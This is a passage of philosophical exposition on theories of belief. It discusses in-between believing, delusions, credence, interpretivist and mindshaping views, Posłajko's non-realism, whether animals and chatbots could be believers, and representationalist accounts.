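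She is more doubtful about disrupted motivation, which Bayne and Pacherie also mention. Some people with schizophrenia fail to pursue a benefit because they have trouble seeing it as important or keeping it in mind. A man who can't keep in mind that his wife is in danger lacks part of what believing it involves.

Patients with delusions differ in how they respond to counter-evidence. Tumulty cites a 1993 study by Buchanan and colleagues, in which interviewers gave patients evidence against their delusions. Of 56 patients who did not act on their delusions, 45 ignored the evidence and 8 changed how convinced they were. Of 33 who sometimes did, only 9 ignored it and 12 changed how convinced they were. The patients who acted more like believers also tended to respond to counter-evidence more like believers, so some delusions are probably much closer to paradigmatic belief than others.

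In what she calls a modest defence, Bortolotti replied that treating delusions as beliefs doesn't tell us everything we want to know but is at least as good as the alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and other critics of the in-between view argue that delusions help explain and predict what patients intentionally do, as beliefs would. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Nondoxasticism*, thinks that mixed states may fit patients better but that it is unclear what such states explain. This objection has some force, because if we hear only that a patient is in between, we can predict little until we know which dispositions he has. If we hear that he believes his wife is an impostor, we expect him to do something about it, but that clearer prediction is often wrong.

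Most people seem willing to call these states beliefs. In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) gave 5,788 people in 22 countries a story about Don, who says after a brain injury that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version he refuses to eat with her or share her bed, and in the other he continues to do both. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, 91 per cent said that Don believed his wife had been replaced in the first version, and 80 per cent said so in the second. Rose and colleagues conclude that once people hear a sincere assertion, they largely disregard behaviour that conflicts with it.

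Participants could choose only between "believes" and "does not believe", so the experiment couldn't identify anyone who thought neither was quite right. Behaviour also made more difference in some places, such as Guangzhou, where the gap was 34 percentage points. Still, the result fits poorly with Schwitzgebel's claim in *Mad Belief?* (2011) that the assumptions behind ordinary talk of belief start to break down when someone departs too far from the usual pattern. Most participants didn't seem to find that those assumptions had broken down.

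### Middling confidence

Geraldine is confident at lunch that Adam doesn't smoke, and confident at two in the morning that he does. If she were simply unsure, with a credence of 0.6 that he smokes, she might also sound like a believer at some times and not at others. But Schwitzgebel argues that she isn't uncertain in the way people are about an election or the toss of a die.

A bet shows how a steady credence differs from one that shifts during the day. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Adam smokes. If Geraldine's credence that he smokes is always 0.6, she would value the ticket at 60 cents at any hour. If her credence is 0.1 at lunch and 0.9 at night, she would sell the ticket for 20 cents at lunch and buy it back for 80 cents that night, losing 60 cents whether or not he smokes. New evidence could make a single change of mind reasonable, but Geraldine would be ready to sell again at lunch the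 next day.

Rowbottom thinks that degrees of belief can handle such cases. He concentrates on Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, who feels sure in some settings that God exists and equally sure in others that he doesn't, but he says that his criticism also applies to the examples in the 2002 paper. His point is that confidence depends on background information. Writing *D(p, B)* for someone's degree of belief in *p* given information *B*, a person can consistently have

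*D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1.*

Judging by how Adam behaves at dinner, Geraldine might be certain that he doesn't smoke, but judging by how he looks at two in the morning, she might be certain that he does.

But at lunch on Monday, she still has the information from Saturday night. If Adam's bloodshot eyes convinced her on Saturday, they should still convince her, unless she has forgotten them or thought of an innocent explanation. For cases in which only a person's mood changes, Rowbottom replies instead that degrees of belief can be unstable, and that being in between might just be having a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. He also warns against judging confidence by feeling because, as Frank Ramsey pointed out, people often feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. Ramsey therefore proposed measuring confidence by bets.

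An unstable credence describes Geraldine better than a middling one, but specifying it requires a list of situations with a number for each, and that list is already part of her dispositional profile. Juliet is harder to describe in terms of credence. She would presumably bet on racial equality at any time, so her credence in it is stable. Adding her credences about individual students, which would be too low for the Black students, would capture much of her bias. But she would then have high confidence in the general claim and a set of particular opinions that don't fit it, which isn't middling confidence in anything.

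Rowbottom also argues that the dispositional treatment is worse off. He imagines a skater on thin ice who has every disposition on Ryle's list except those that would let other people know about the danger. This skater has only part of the pattern, but he is sure the ice is thin and would love to see someone fall through, so he is not in between believing and not believing. Rowbottom also asks how anyone could measure what proportion of the dispositions a person has if the list never ends.

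He accepts that Schwitzgebel's discussion of excuses deals with the prankster, whose silence has an obvious motive. The prankster would presumably shout if his own daughter skated towards the thin patch. Geraldine has no such motive at lunch. The counting problem is more serious, since the answer depends on how one divides up the list, as Ellen's score did. Schwitzgebel can reply that he relies on judgment about which dispositions matter and never needed an exact proportion. Credences then keep one advantage, because the rules of probability specify exactly how they should fit together.

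### Belief that changes from moment to moment

If Geraldine's confidence swings, she may believe one thing at lunch and the opposite at night. Schwitzgebel asks what such a person believes the rest of the time. Suppose Juliet is mowing the lawn alone, not thinking about race or intelligence. Unlike whether she is jogging, whether she has a standing belief shouldn't depend on what she is doing now. The same difficulty arises when Geraldine is at work, absorbed in a client's account.

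One could say that Juliet keeps whichever belief she had last. She would then have the racist belief if she had just been grading and the egalitarian one if she had just come from a debate, even if she would react to the next person she met the same way in either case. Or one could say that what she believes while mowing depends on how she would think and react in other situations, which amounts to Schwitzgebel's answer.

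The two sides can also appear at the same moment, without any change from one belief to the other. Juliet might read a Black student's essay on the equal intelligence of the races, agree with its conclusion, and give it a lower grade than it deserves.

The idea works better for Ben and the closed bridge. Schwitzgebel allows that when Ben reads the email, all his dispositions may briefly fit the belief that the bridge is closed, so that he fully believes it and then returns to an in-between state.

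### A hidden fact

Schwitzgebel rejects the suggestion that Geraldine believes one thing or the other and we just don't know which. He argues that we could know everything about her and still be unable to say. The more we learn about Rowbottom's prankster, the more clearly a single belief explains everything he does, whereas some new facts about Geraldine support one answer and some support the other. This is good evidence that more observations of the same sort wouldn't settle what she believes, but it doesn't show that there is nothing else to find. Someone who takes beliefs to be stored representations would look for one in her head, or perhaps for two that contradict each other.

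Some philosophers think they can say what people like Juliet believe. According to Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, she believes the races are equally intelligent, because belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls Juliet's automatic reactions *aliefs*. In one of Gendler's examples, a man trembles on a glass floor high in the air although he believes it will hold him. David Hunter holds instead that people can believe things they judge to be false, which would make Juliet's belief the racist one.

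Schwitzgebel agrees about the glass floor, since the man departs from the pattern only narrowly and arguably has an excuse. But he doubts that evidence leaves automatic reactions unchanged. Someone who starts parking in a new lot may turn towards it without thinking when leaving the office. Plant and colleagues reported in 2009 that implicit prejudice against Black people fell dramatically with extended exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Juliet's politics may also influence her considered opinion more than she realises.

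Schwitzgebel objects that Hunter's view leaves out what Juliet concludes on reflection and would defend in an argument. He admits that if he had to choose, he would attribute the racist belief to her, because it fits more of her daily behaviour. He argues against Gendler and Zimmerman partly on the moral ground that if sincere judgment were enough for belief, people could too easily assure themselves that they had no racist beliefs. This moral concern is a reason to be careful with the word "belief", but it isn't evidence about Juliet's mind.

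### Why divided beliefs seem worse than divided characters

Geraldine seems confused, while someone who is outgoing in some ways and shy in others does not, which is odd if beliefs are like personality traits. Schwitzgebel has said that this difference probably troubles him more than any other objection to his account.

He first argues that the difference is smaller than it seems. Someone who longed for parties whenever the wall beside her was beige and dreaded them whenever it was white would seem very odd, and she would keep accepting invitations she later regretted. Some mixtures in belief are also rational, including moderate confidence and the driver's wordless skill. He explains the remaining difference by the practical value of keeping track of one's surroundings, though in 2015 he hadn't decided whether this was enough.

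Part of the demand for consistency seems to be social. Schwitzgebel notes that people are uneasy about someone who loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others for no apparent reason, and want to know whether she "really" likes it. But beliefs can also be true or false. Someone who is only partly extraverted isn't wrong about anything, whereas Adam either smokes or doesn't, so some of Geraldine's reactions must not fit the facts. This is easy to explain if a belief starts with a content and the dispositions follow from it. A dispositionalist has to find the explanation in the normative side of the stereotypes.

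### Vague words and divided minds

Some cases fall between believing and not believing partly because the word "believes" is vague. In *Mad Belief?*, Schwitzgebel imagines Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. However, she says that most are black, wouldn't suggest pearls to a friend looking for white jewellery, and shows her "belief" by flushing on the left side of her body when she talks on the phone. Clearly she doesn't believe it. If she stood at the start of a long row of people, each slightly more like an ordinary believer than the one before, it would be hard to accept that belief began at one exact place, just as no single extra millimetre makes a man tall.

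Juliet is more like Villia, who is honest except about her dating life, than like a man of borderline height, because dispositions vary in many ways at once and height varies in only one. Juliet clearly meets some of the conditions for believing in racial equality and clearly fails others, and the meaning of "believes" doesn't determine how to weigh them. Although her mind is divided, someone could in principle describe exactly how she would react to every student she might meet.

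In other cases the mind itself may be indeterminate. The man who took a vow of silence at first held back his disposition to state his opinions, and later lost it. Tumulty points out that there may have been no sharp line between the two, so for a while it may have been indeterminate whether he still had the disposition. She also argues that it may be indeterminate what a Capgras patient's attitude is about. If he says that an impostor has replaced his wife but calmly shares a bed with the supposed impostor, Tumulty doubts that we can assume he has a definite grasp of that thought and ask only what attitude he takes to it.

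None of this requires giving up the rule that every statement is either true or false. Schwitzgebel suggests that someone who wants to keep the rule could say it is false that Juliet believes the races are equal, false that she believes they aren't, and true that she "in-between believes" each. There would still be borderline cases between believing and in-between believing.

Accepting in-between cases doesn't require dispositionalism. Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects, and a state can have some of these without the others. Representationalists require a representation that the mind uses in the right way, and a mind might use it that way only some of the time. Schwitzgebel grants that the popular picture of beliefs as sentences in a "belief box" makes belief seem all-or-nothing only because of the metaphor. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*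 (2023), he still counts gradual change and in-between cases as a problem for representationalism. Moore and Botterill deny that these give his account an advantage.

Philosophers can also insist that every belief is either present or absent. As Tumulty notes, they might then have to accept that people often say false things about others' beliefs because it is convenient. They would also have to decide whether Juliet's arguments or her grading determines what she believes. Whichever they choose, a Black student choosing a course needs to know how Juliet grades, and an opponent preparing for a debate needs to know what she will argue. A yes-or-no answer or a single number wouldn't give both of them the information they need.

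## Belief as something partly made by the people who attribute it

On Schwitzgebel's definition, whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge depends on how well he matches the pattern that people associate with that belief, and so depends partly on those people. *Interpretivists* give other people a larger role. They hold that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it.

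### Davidson's stranger and Dennett's chess computer

Donald Davidson approached belief by asking how we could understand someone whose language we don't know. An interpreter needs some idea of what the stranger believes to tell what her words mean, and vice versa. Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume she is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of her, and then look for the meanings and beliefs that together make the best sense of what she says and does.

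People who share a language also have to work out each other's meanings and beliefs together. In an example Davidson gave in 1974, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. The friend may have mistaken one boat for the other. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word "yawl" differently and has no false belief about the boat. Davidson held that a speaker believes what a fully informed interpreter, reasoning in this way, would conclude he believes. He also argued that creatures without language have no beliefs.

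Daniel Dennett's interpreter can attribute beliefs without any conversation. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, illustrates this with a game of chess against a computer. You could try to predict the computer's next move from the electrical state of its chips (Dennett's "physical stance") or from how its program works (his "design stance"), but neither is practical during a game. Instead, you take the *intentional stance*. You assume that the computer knows the rules and the position and wants to checkmate you, and you expect the most rational move given those beliefs and that desire. If you have left your queen undefended, you expect to lose it. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer. He accepted that two interpreters might attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person without any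 deeper fact making one of them right.

Both philosophers relied on idealised standards, such as perfect rationality or complete evidence. Alex Byrne argued in 1998 that this leaves interpretivists with a dilemma. If what people believe depends on an ideal interpreter, it has little to do with the real people who interpret one another. If it depends on what real people judge, nobody can be wrong about what someone else believes. Posłajko later took up this argument.

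### Fitting someone's model

In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Devin Sanchez Curry (2021) argues that interpretivists can escape the dilemma by separating how people conceive of a belief from whether they are right that a particular person has it. In one example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him condemn factory farming, sees him refuse meat several times, and concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Nadia has a *model* of this belief, a conception of what someone who holds it is like. In her model, such a person avoids burgers even when alone and is sincere about factory farms. George eats burgers when alone and is insincere about factory farms, so he doesn't fit her model. Nadia is therefore wrong by her own standard, and interpretivists don't need an ideal interpreter to explain why.

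Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, combines this idea with dispositionalism. On his view, a person believes a claim if the way he tends to behave, think and feel fits some real attributor's model of someone who takes that claim to be true. The attributor must have the model, but she need never apply it to him. A hermit nobody has ever thought about can therefore have beliefs, as long as he fits a model that somebody has.

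Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, illustrates the definition with Alicja, who says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Jan's and Lena's brains may have little in common that is relevant to this belief, but both friends act, think and feel as Alicja would expect. They would bet on Poland. They feel free to turn down her invitation to watch Sunday's match because they expect more matches in the summer. If Poland fails to qualify, they will be bewildered. Alicja can benefit from knowing this, and can even make money from it by betting with their bookmaker on how they will bet.

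Curry also thinks that the belief is about Poland's chances because Alicja's model represents Jan and Lena as believing that Poland will qualify. But then something has to explain why Alicja's own representation is about Jan, Lena and Poland. Curry admits that he has only postponed this problem.

Posłajko shares Curry's view that beliefs are not inner parts of the mind, but objects that a dispositionalist doesn't need interpreters and can simply say that Jan and Lena have the appropriate dispositions. Curry replies that something has to make those dispositions the appropriate ones. People have countless tendencies, and nothing about placing a bet, declining an invitation and feeling bewildered shows that these belong together. Someone could say that a single inner state produces all three, but then the belief would be that state rather than the surface pattern. Curry thinks the only option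 left is that people's models group them together. He adds that Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are models of this kind, which makes Schwitzgebel partly an interpretivist already.

Curry compares beliefs to poisons. A chemist who looked only at the formulas of arsenic, cyanide and snake venom would see no reason to group them. They belong together because they harm or kill living things. If there were no organisms, these substances could still exist with the same chemistry, but according to Curry there would be no reason to group them. Still, poisons are real, and nothing becomes poisonous just because someone thinks it is. Similarly, Jan and Lena could have all their dispositions without any interpreters, but the dispositions would amount to a belief only in relation to a model like Alicja's.

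The comparison shows that something can depend on a relation and still be real, but it gives less support to the claim that beliefs require *actual* interpreters. A toxin on a lifeless planet is arguably still poisonous, because it would kill anyone who swallowed it. A dispositionalist could likewise say that human stereotypes pick out a pattern that would exist even if no one had those stereotypes.

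Some philosophers make a similar objection about early humans, who presumably had beliefs before they could attribute any. Curry answers that when we imagine these people, we apply our own models to them, and relative to those models they may well have had beliefs. This narrows the disagreement to worlds in which nobody ever interprets anyone.

### When attributors differ

A person can fit a model more or less well, so Curry's definition allows for in-between cases, as Schwitzgebel's does. On his definition, what a person believes can also depend on who attributes the belief, because attributors don't all have the same model. Curry cites evidence that the details of the model vary between cultures and subcultures, and perhaps between individuals. He says a parishioner may objectively believe one thing in relation to the priest's model and a different thing in relation to the deacon's.

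Curry's view fits the case of Juliet, the professor who argues for racial equality but underrates her Black students. A student whose model of the belief is mostly about how people treat others could correctly say that Juliet lacks it, and a debating opponent whose model is mostly about arguments could correctly say that she has it. But two people arguing about what Juliet *really* believes would think they were contradicting each other, while on Curry's view they might both be right. The view also explains how Nadia can be wrong about George much better than it explains how she could be wrong about what the belief involves.

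### Mindshaping

Suppose Alicja's friend Jan tells her that Poland will qualify and then bets against Poland. She could decide that she was wrong about what he believes, but she could also ask him to explain himself or to change his bet. Zawidzki points out that people can't treat ordinary hypotheses about causes this way. Someone who infers from her symptoms that she has COVID, and then tests negative, has to give up the idea because there is nobody she can ask to be more consistent.

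Victoria McGeer wrote in 2007 about this "regulative dimension" of everyday psychology. Zawidzki's 2013 book on the subject, *Mindshaping*, covers social practices such as imitation, teaching, storytelling and norm enforcement, which lead people to behave, think and feel as others expect. For example, parents who hear their daughter say that hitting is wrong, and then see her hit her brother, will usually remind her of what she said. According to the mindshaping hypothesis, people coordinate well largely because of such practices. They don't have to be exceptionally good at guessing one another's thoughts and feelings, because their upbringing has made them easier to understand.

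Two claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that the *category* of belief is socially constructed, because attributors' models determine which dispositions make up a belief. The second is that social practices shape people's *dispositions* to fit those models better than they otherwise would. Curry's comparison between beliefs and nutritious food helps to show the difference. A peach is nutritious only in relation to the digestive systems of the animals that eat it, and this would be true even if peaches had evolved without any animals around. In fact, peaches and the animals that eat them evolved together, which is more like the second claim.

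Either claim could be true without the other. An alien that had just landed might fit Alicja's model perfectly, even though no human had ever taught or corrected the alien. And someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations can agree that upbringing affects what people store and how consistently they use it.

If mindshaping works as its proponents think, it helps explain why clear cases of belief are so common. People who say that the ice is thin and then skate on it have to explain themselves, and most people try to avoid that by acting in line with what they say. Without this pressure, more people might be like Geraldine, who denies that her son smokes and then accuses him of it. The pressure presumably affects what others can see more than it affects private feelings and snap judgments like Juliet's. But it can't be the whole explanation. A cat that has seen where its food is will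 go there without anyone correcting it, because animals that act on what they know do better than animals that don't.

### "Think" and "believe"

People hold each other to some beliefs more than to others. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* (Westra, 2023) compares two people with false beliefs. Sally thinks her marble is in the basket where she left it, but Anne moved it to a box while Sally was out. A supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory told a television interviewer in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president. If Sally came back and looked in the box, onlookers would probably decide that they had been wrong about what she believed. If the QAnon supporter admitted that Trump wasn't running the government, his friends would probably accuse him of disloyalty.

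Westra concludes that people have two concepts of belief. They use the *epistemic* concept to track what others take to be true, and so to predict what they will do. They use the *symbolic* concept for attitudes that signal a person's social identity, often in religion, morality or politics, which they monitor to enforce norms. English speakers tend to express the first with "think" and the second with "believe". For example, many American households have a lawn sign that begins "In this house, we believe" and lists political commitments. The sign would sound half-hearted if it said "we think" instead.

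Some of Westra's evidence comes from experiments on word choice. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen (2021) gave participants short stories with a gap to fill. Two versions of a story had the same proposition, for example that aspirin was not a cure, but one gave it a religious context (prayer works better) and the other a practical one (aspirin hadn't worked before). Participants were much more likely to choose "believe" over "think" in the religious version. A later study found a similar tendency among speakers of Fante, Thai, Mandarin and Bislama. In an earlier study, adults and children aged five to ten were more willing to say that both sides could be right in a disagreement about religion than in one about the size of germs.

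Word choice can also affect judgments about in-between cases. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015) described Karen, whose parents taught her that the sun goes round the earth. She can answer questions about the modern theory in her physics class, but she still feels torn. Participants were more willing to say that people like Karen *think* "on some level" what they have learned than to say that they *believe* it. The words "on some level" may account for part of this difference, since they weaken the claim.

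Westra distinguishes confidence in a belief from its importance to one's identity, in reply to the suggestion that "believe" might just indicate greater confidence. He is very confident that Toronto is in Canada, but this hardly matters to who he is. People's confidence in controversial beliefs tends to rise and fall over time, and many religious believers struggle with doubt. A symbolic belief can therefore be highly entrenched even when the person has only modest confidence in it.

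Before the 2016 US election, millions of people believed that Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington restaurant. One armed man went there to free the children. Most of the others shared the story among themselves, and some left bad reviews of the restaurant. Their belief may have been a nearly paradigmatic symbolic belief, but it fit the stereotype of an epistemic belief poorly, because people who thought that children were in danger would normally do more.

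Curry doubts that there are two separate concepts, and suspects that nearly every attribution of belief has both functions in different proportions. When a Northerner says that Southerners think 60 degrees Fahrenheit is bitterly cold, he may be emphasising how different they are from him and also working out that he should bring extra sweaters to the cookout. The experiments show that people use different words for different kinds of belief, which fits either view.

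### Existing without being real

Posłajko agrees with Curry that it is true to say that Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify. Yet in his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) he argues that beliefs exist but are not real. A 2026 issue of the journal *Studia Semiotyczne* is about the book. In its introduction, also titled *Unreal Beliefs*, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski compare his view to the way we can truly call something a chair without supposing that chairs are a natural kind.

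The argument begins with David Lewis's idea that any collection of actual or possible things, however arbitrary, has a corresponding property, such as being either a teaspoon or a volcano. Some properties are more *natural* than others, and those of fundamental physics are the most natural. Posłajko counts a property as real if it is reasonably natural, which requires meeting three conditions. The things that have the property must be objectively similar in some way, the property must help to explain what causes what, and more fundamental facts must partly explain the property.

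Posłajko then argues that we have little evidence that beliefs meet any of these conditions. We may learn very little about what else Jan and Lena have in common from knowing that they share a belief. Their brain states cause them to cheer and place bets, and it is doubtful that the content of the belief is a further cause. Philosophers also have not convincingly explained how physical facts could make a state be about Poland. Posłajko considers this the best conclusion from the present evidence, but accepts that new evidence could overturn it.

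Money seems to be real in this sense even though people created it, so beliefs might be too. Posłajko anticipated this reply and answered it by comparing belief with race. Social scientists can explain a good deal by studying how people sort others into races and treat them accordingly, but this doesn't show that the members of a race share any important properties. Similarly, he says, discoveries about mindshaping and about people who attribute beliefs wouldn't show that *believers* have anything important in common.

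Curry accepts the point about race but thinks belief is different. Philosophers who reject the reality of race usually say that races don't exist at all. If so, nobody ever classifies anyone by race correctly, and correct classification can't explain anything. Similarly, accusations of witchcraft led to many deaths although none of the accused was a witch. But Posłajko agrees that some attributions of belief are correct, and for Alicja it matters which ones. If she is wrong about what Jan and Lena believe, she will probably mispredict their bets and lose her own. She attributes the same belief whether she is right or wrong, so the difference in outcome has to come from something about Jan and Lena. Curry admits that this isn't a proof, because how much beliefs cause is an empirical question.

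In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko replies to his critics in the same issue. He thinks Curry confuses a category that people can apply correctly with one that supports interesting predictions. We can correctly call many people heads of state, but some have purely ceremonial duties and others are near-dictators, so little of interest is true of all of them. Valves, too, have nothing in common beyond being valves, whereas predators apparently share many features besides hunting. Posłajko thinks people who share a belief are more like valves than predators, in that they have little else in common.

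His reason is the point Chisholm used against behaviourism, that what a belief leads someone to do depends on her other beliefs and desires. In an example from Crispin Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in happily because she likes cold water. Posłajko concludes that the belief gives us hardly any expectations about her, except that she will say the sea is cold or nod when someone else says it. This is close to Moore and Botterill's complaint about thin stereotypes.

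Posłajko is right that a category can apply correctly without supporting predictions. But Curry also argued that Alicja predicts her friends better when she is right about their beliefs, and the example of heads of state doesn't answer that. The cold sea example shows only that a belief predicts little *by itself*. Nobody can predict where a ball will go from its mass alone either, without knowing the forces on it, but mass still helps explain the ball's motion. Posłajko could fairly reply that physics has an exact law connecting mass, force and acceleration, while nobody has one connecting belief, desire and action. Since he treats reality as a matter of degree, this would put beliefs somewhere in the middle of his scale, though he himself places them below money.

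### Two ways to be a natural kind

Zawidzki criticizes Posłajko for looking for a mechanism behind belief only inside the head. On Richard Boyd's account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, as natural selection maintains the features of a species. Zawidzki suggests two mechanisms that could keep the properties of belief together.

One explanation for why the intentional stance predicts behaviour is natural selection, as Dennett proposed. Evolution favours well-designed creatures, which mostly do what makes sense given their needs and surroundings, so people can predict their behaviour by taking the intentional stance. These creatures don't need inner statements of the rules they follow, just as a bird's wing doesn't need to contain the principles of aerodynamics. Zawidzki acknowledges several problems with this proposal, including that natural selection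 doesn't always produce the best design.

The other mechanism is social. Robert Brandom described a "game of giving and asking for reasons", in which speakers take on commitments and hold each other to them. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is *committed* to Columbus being south of Cleveland. She is also *entitled* to add that Cleveland lies to the east or west of Columbus, since nothing she has said rules this out. Zawidzki suggests that to believe that Cleveland is north of Columbus is to occupy a specific social role. A community maintains this role, like the role of mother, through shared attitudes about what people in it must and may do. We can predict that she will agree that Columbus is south of Cleveland because the people around her have shaped her to honour her commitments. Brandom criticised naturalistic accounts of belief, so Zawidzki is adapting his idea to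 a different purpose.

Posłajko agrees that being a believer is a social role but thinks the role is too thin to support many predictions. He also suggests that quick, automatic processes that don't involve attributing beliefs may explain why people predict each other successfully. Zawidzki accepts that people often manage without the concept of belief but thinks long-term planning frequently depends on it. For example, a detective who wants to trick a suspect into incriminating himself has to keep track of what the suspect does and doesn't know.

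The detective is a good example, but one example can't show how often people rely on the concept. Posłajko admits that he can't conclusively prove that beliefs aren't a natural social kind, and says that his critics have offered only optimism that they are. Fairly ordinary evidence could help, such as measuring how much better people predict a stranger's choices after learning what she believes.

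### Which animals and machines could believe

Dennett's standard counts any animal or chess computer as a believer if people can predict its behaviour well enough from the intentional stance. Yet according to Posłajko, Dennett eventually denied that current language models are true believers and called them "counterfeit people".

On Curry's view, a creature can have beliefs without having a model of belief, as long as somebody has one. In *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, Curry (2023) describes his cats meowing desperately in the evening because they mistakenly believe it is dinner time. The cats don't need to understand that other creatures have beliefs. They only need to fit his model of a cat that takes it to be dinner time, which includes whining and rubbing against his legs, whereas the model for a human includes complaining in words.

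On this view, something isn't a believer just because people are inclined to call it one. Piping plovers lure predators away from their nests by acting as if they had a broken wing. This looks like a deliberate trick, but they do it whenever a predator comes near, even if the nest is empty, so someone who credits a plover with a belief about how to deceive predators is probably making the same sort of mistake as Nadia. It would also be a mistake to attribute a belief to a thermostat because one imagined it was aware of its reading or wanted to tell people how cold it was.

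The same test would apply to robots and chatbots. A machine with only the outward behaviour would fit most models of human belief imperfectly, because those models also include thoughts and feelings. But people could develop special models for chatbots, as they have for cats. Whether a chatbot has beliefs would then depend partly on the people who use it. It might come to have beliefs without any change in its program, much as a fruit could become nutritious when an animal evolved that could digest it.

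On Brandom's account, believers must themselves take part in giving and asking for reasons. He imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't grasp that a red thing is coloured or that it can't also be green all over, so it hasn't claimed anything. Cats, plovers and chess computers don't give or ask for reasons either, so a view of this kind excludes them, along with babies who haven't begun to learn to do so.

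Language models are harder to classify. They can write out the consequences of an assertion and give reasons when someone challenges it, but it is less clear that anyone can hold them to what they have said. A person who denies what she asserted the day before owes her listeners an explanation, but few users expect a chatbot to answer for what it wrote to somebody else. As Zawidzki reads Brandom, speakers' commitments ultimately depend on what others take them to be, so the status of chatbots could change if people began to treat them differently.

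Posłajko imagines a robot that is "a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and steers itself towards goals that someone else has set. He doubts that it has real beliefs, because nothing it does suggests motives or plans of its own. A cat that goes after its dinner on its own initiative would presumably do better on this test, though the robot would come closer to meeting Brandom's, because it sometimes argues for its answers. Posłajko adds that people should also consider whether calling robots believers would serve their own social and moral aims.

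## Belief as a stored representation

Suppose Alicja is right that her friend Jan thinks Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Dispositionalists say she is right because of how Jan tends to act, feel and reason, and interpretivists add that these tendencies must fit somebody's model. Representationalists appeal to what produces these tendencies. They think Jan has a mental representation that carries the information that Poland will qualify, and that this representation helps cause him to place his bet.

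The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the best-known version of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks which elements water contains, the robot looks up the sentence, combines it with others and answers as a person would. Fodor thought human minds work in much the same way, using a "language of thought" common to the whole species. Philosophers often describe this picture with a metaphor that Schwitzgebel considers misleading, in which boxes stand for different ways of using a sentence. To believe that it is raining is to have the inner sentence IT IS RAINING in one's Belief Box, and to want rain is to have the same sentence in one's Desire Box.

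### What inner sentences would explain

People can hope, fear or doubt what someone else believes. This is easy to understand if the attitudes are different uses of the same inner sentence. People who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually also think that the mouse sees the tiger, presumably because both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. It is hard to say what the parts of a disposition would be. Sentences, like beliefs, are also true or false, while it would be odd to call salt's tendency to dissolve true. Pierre can think that London is ugly and Londres is not, because he has two representations of one city and doesn't know that they represent the same place.

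Inner sentences also suggest how a physical process could be reasoning. A machine can follow a rule that derives Q from IF P THEN Q and P by checking only the shapes of the sentences, whatever P and Q mean. Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3, which fits the rule, since the sentence does not imply that there is a 3 whenever there is an 8.

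### Letting psychology say what belief is

A person can use an inner sentence in many ways, so representationalists must say which use makes it a belief. In 2018 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum proposed leaving this to psychology. On their view, a form of *psychofunctionalism*, beliefs are relations to structured representations, and the laws by which people acquire, store and change their beliefs determine what those relations are. Earlier philosophers who took this approach could name few laws beyond the truism that people do what they think will get them what they want. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think those philosophers should have paid more attention to social psychology.

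Their main example is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants spent a long time turning knobs, a quarter of a turn at a time, for no purpose. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the people waiting outside that the task had been fun. Participants who were paid $1 later reported liking the task more than those who were paid $20 did, although one might expect the larger payment to create a more pleasant memory.

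Festinger attributed such results to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when something conflicts with what they believe. In 1959, $20 was a good enough reason for a small lie. Someone who had lied for $1 had evidence that she was a bad person, which conflicted with her belief that she was a good one. She could resolve the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, because then she hadn't lied.

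Other experiments suggest that people do this without noticing. In a design from 1956, people rank items such as household appliances, choose between two they ranked next to each other, and then rank all the items again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Lieberman and colleagues found this in 2001 even in people with a form of amnesia that prevents them from forming new conscious memories. But the choice can also reveal a slight preference that the first ranking missed, so some of the shift may not be a change of mind.

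Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite the "sleeper effect". Someone reads a rumour in a newspaper she distrusts and dismisses it, but weeks later, after forgetting where she read it, she finds it more believable. If she stored the rumour and its source separately, she could forget the source first. It is less clear why a disposition should get stronger without being exercised.

Schwitzgebel can describe all these changes, for example by saying that the people who received $1 became more disposed to call the task fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that he can't explain them. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and someone disposed to fetch a beer stays on the couch until something happens in her mind, such as the retrieval of a representation. A dispositionalist might reply that whatever underlies the disposition causes the behavior. But no single type of brain state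 seems to underlie the same belief in everyone, and the obvious psychological candidate is a representation. If the dispositionalist says instead that beliefs cause nothing, he can't explain how believing two things leads a person to infer a third, even though Schwitzgebel counts the tendency to draw inferences as part of believing.

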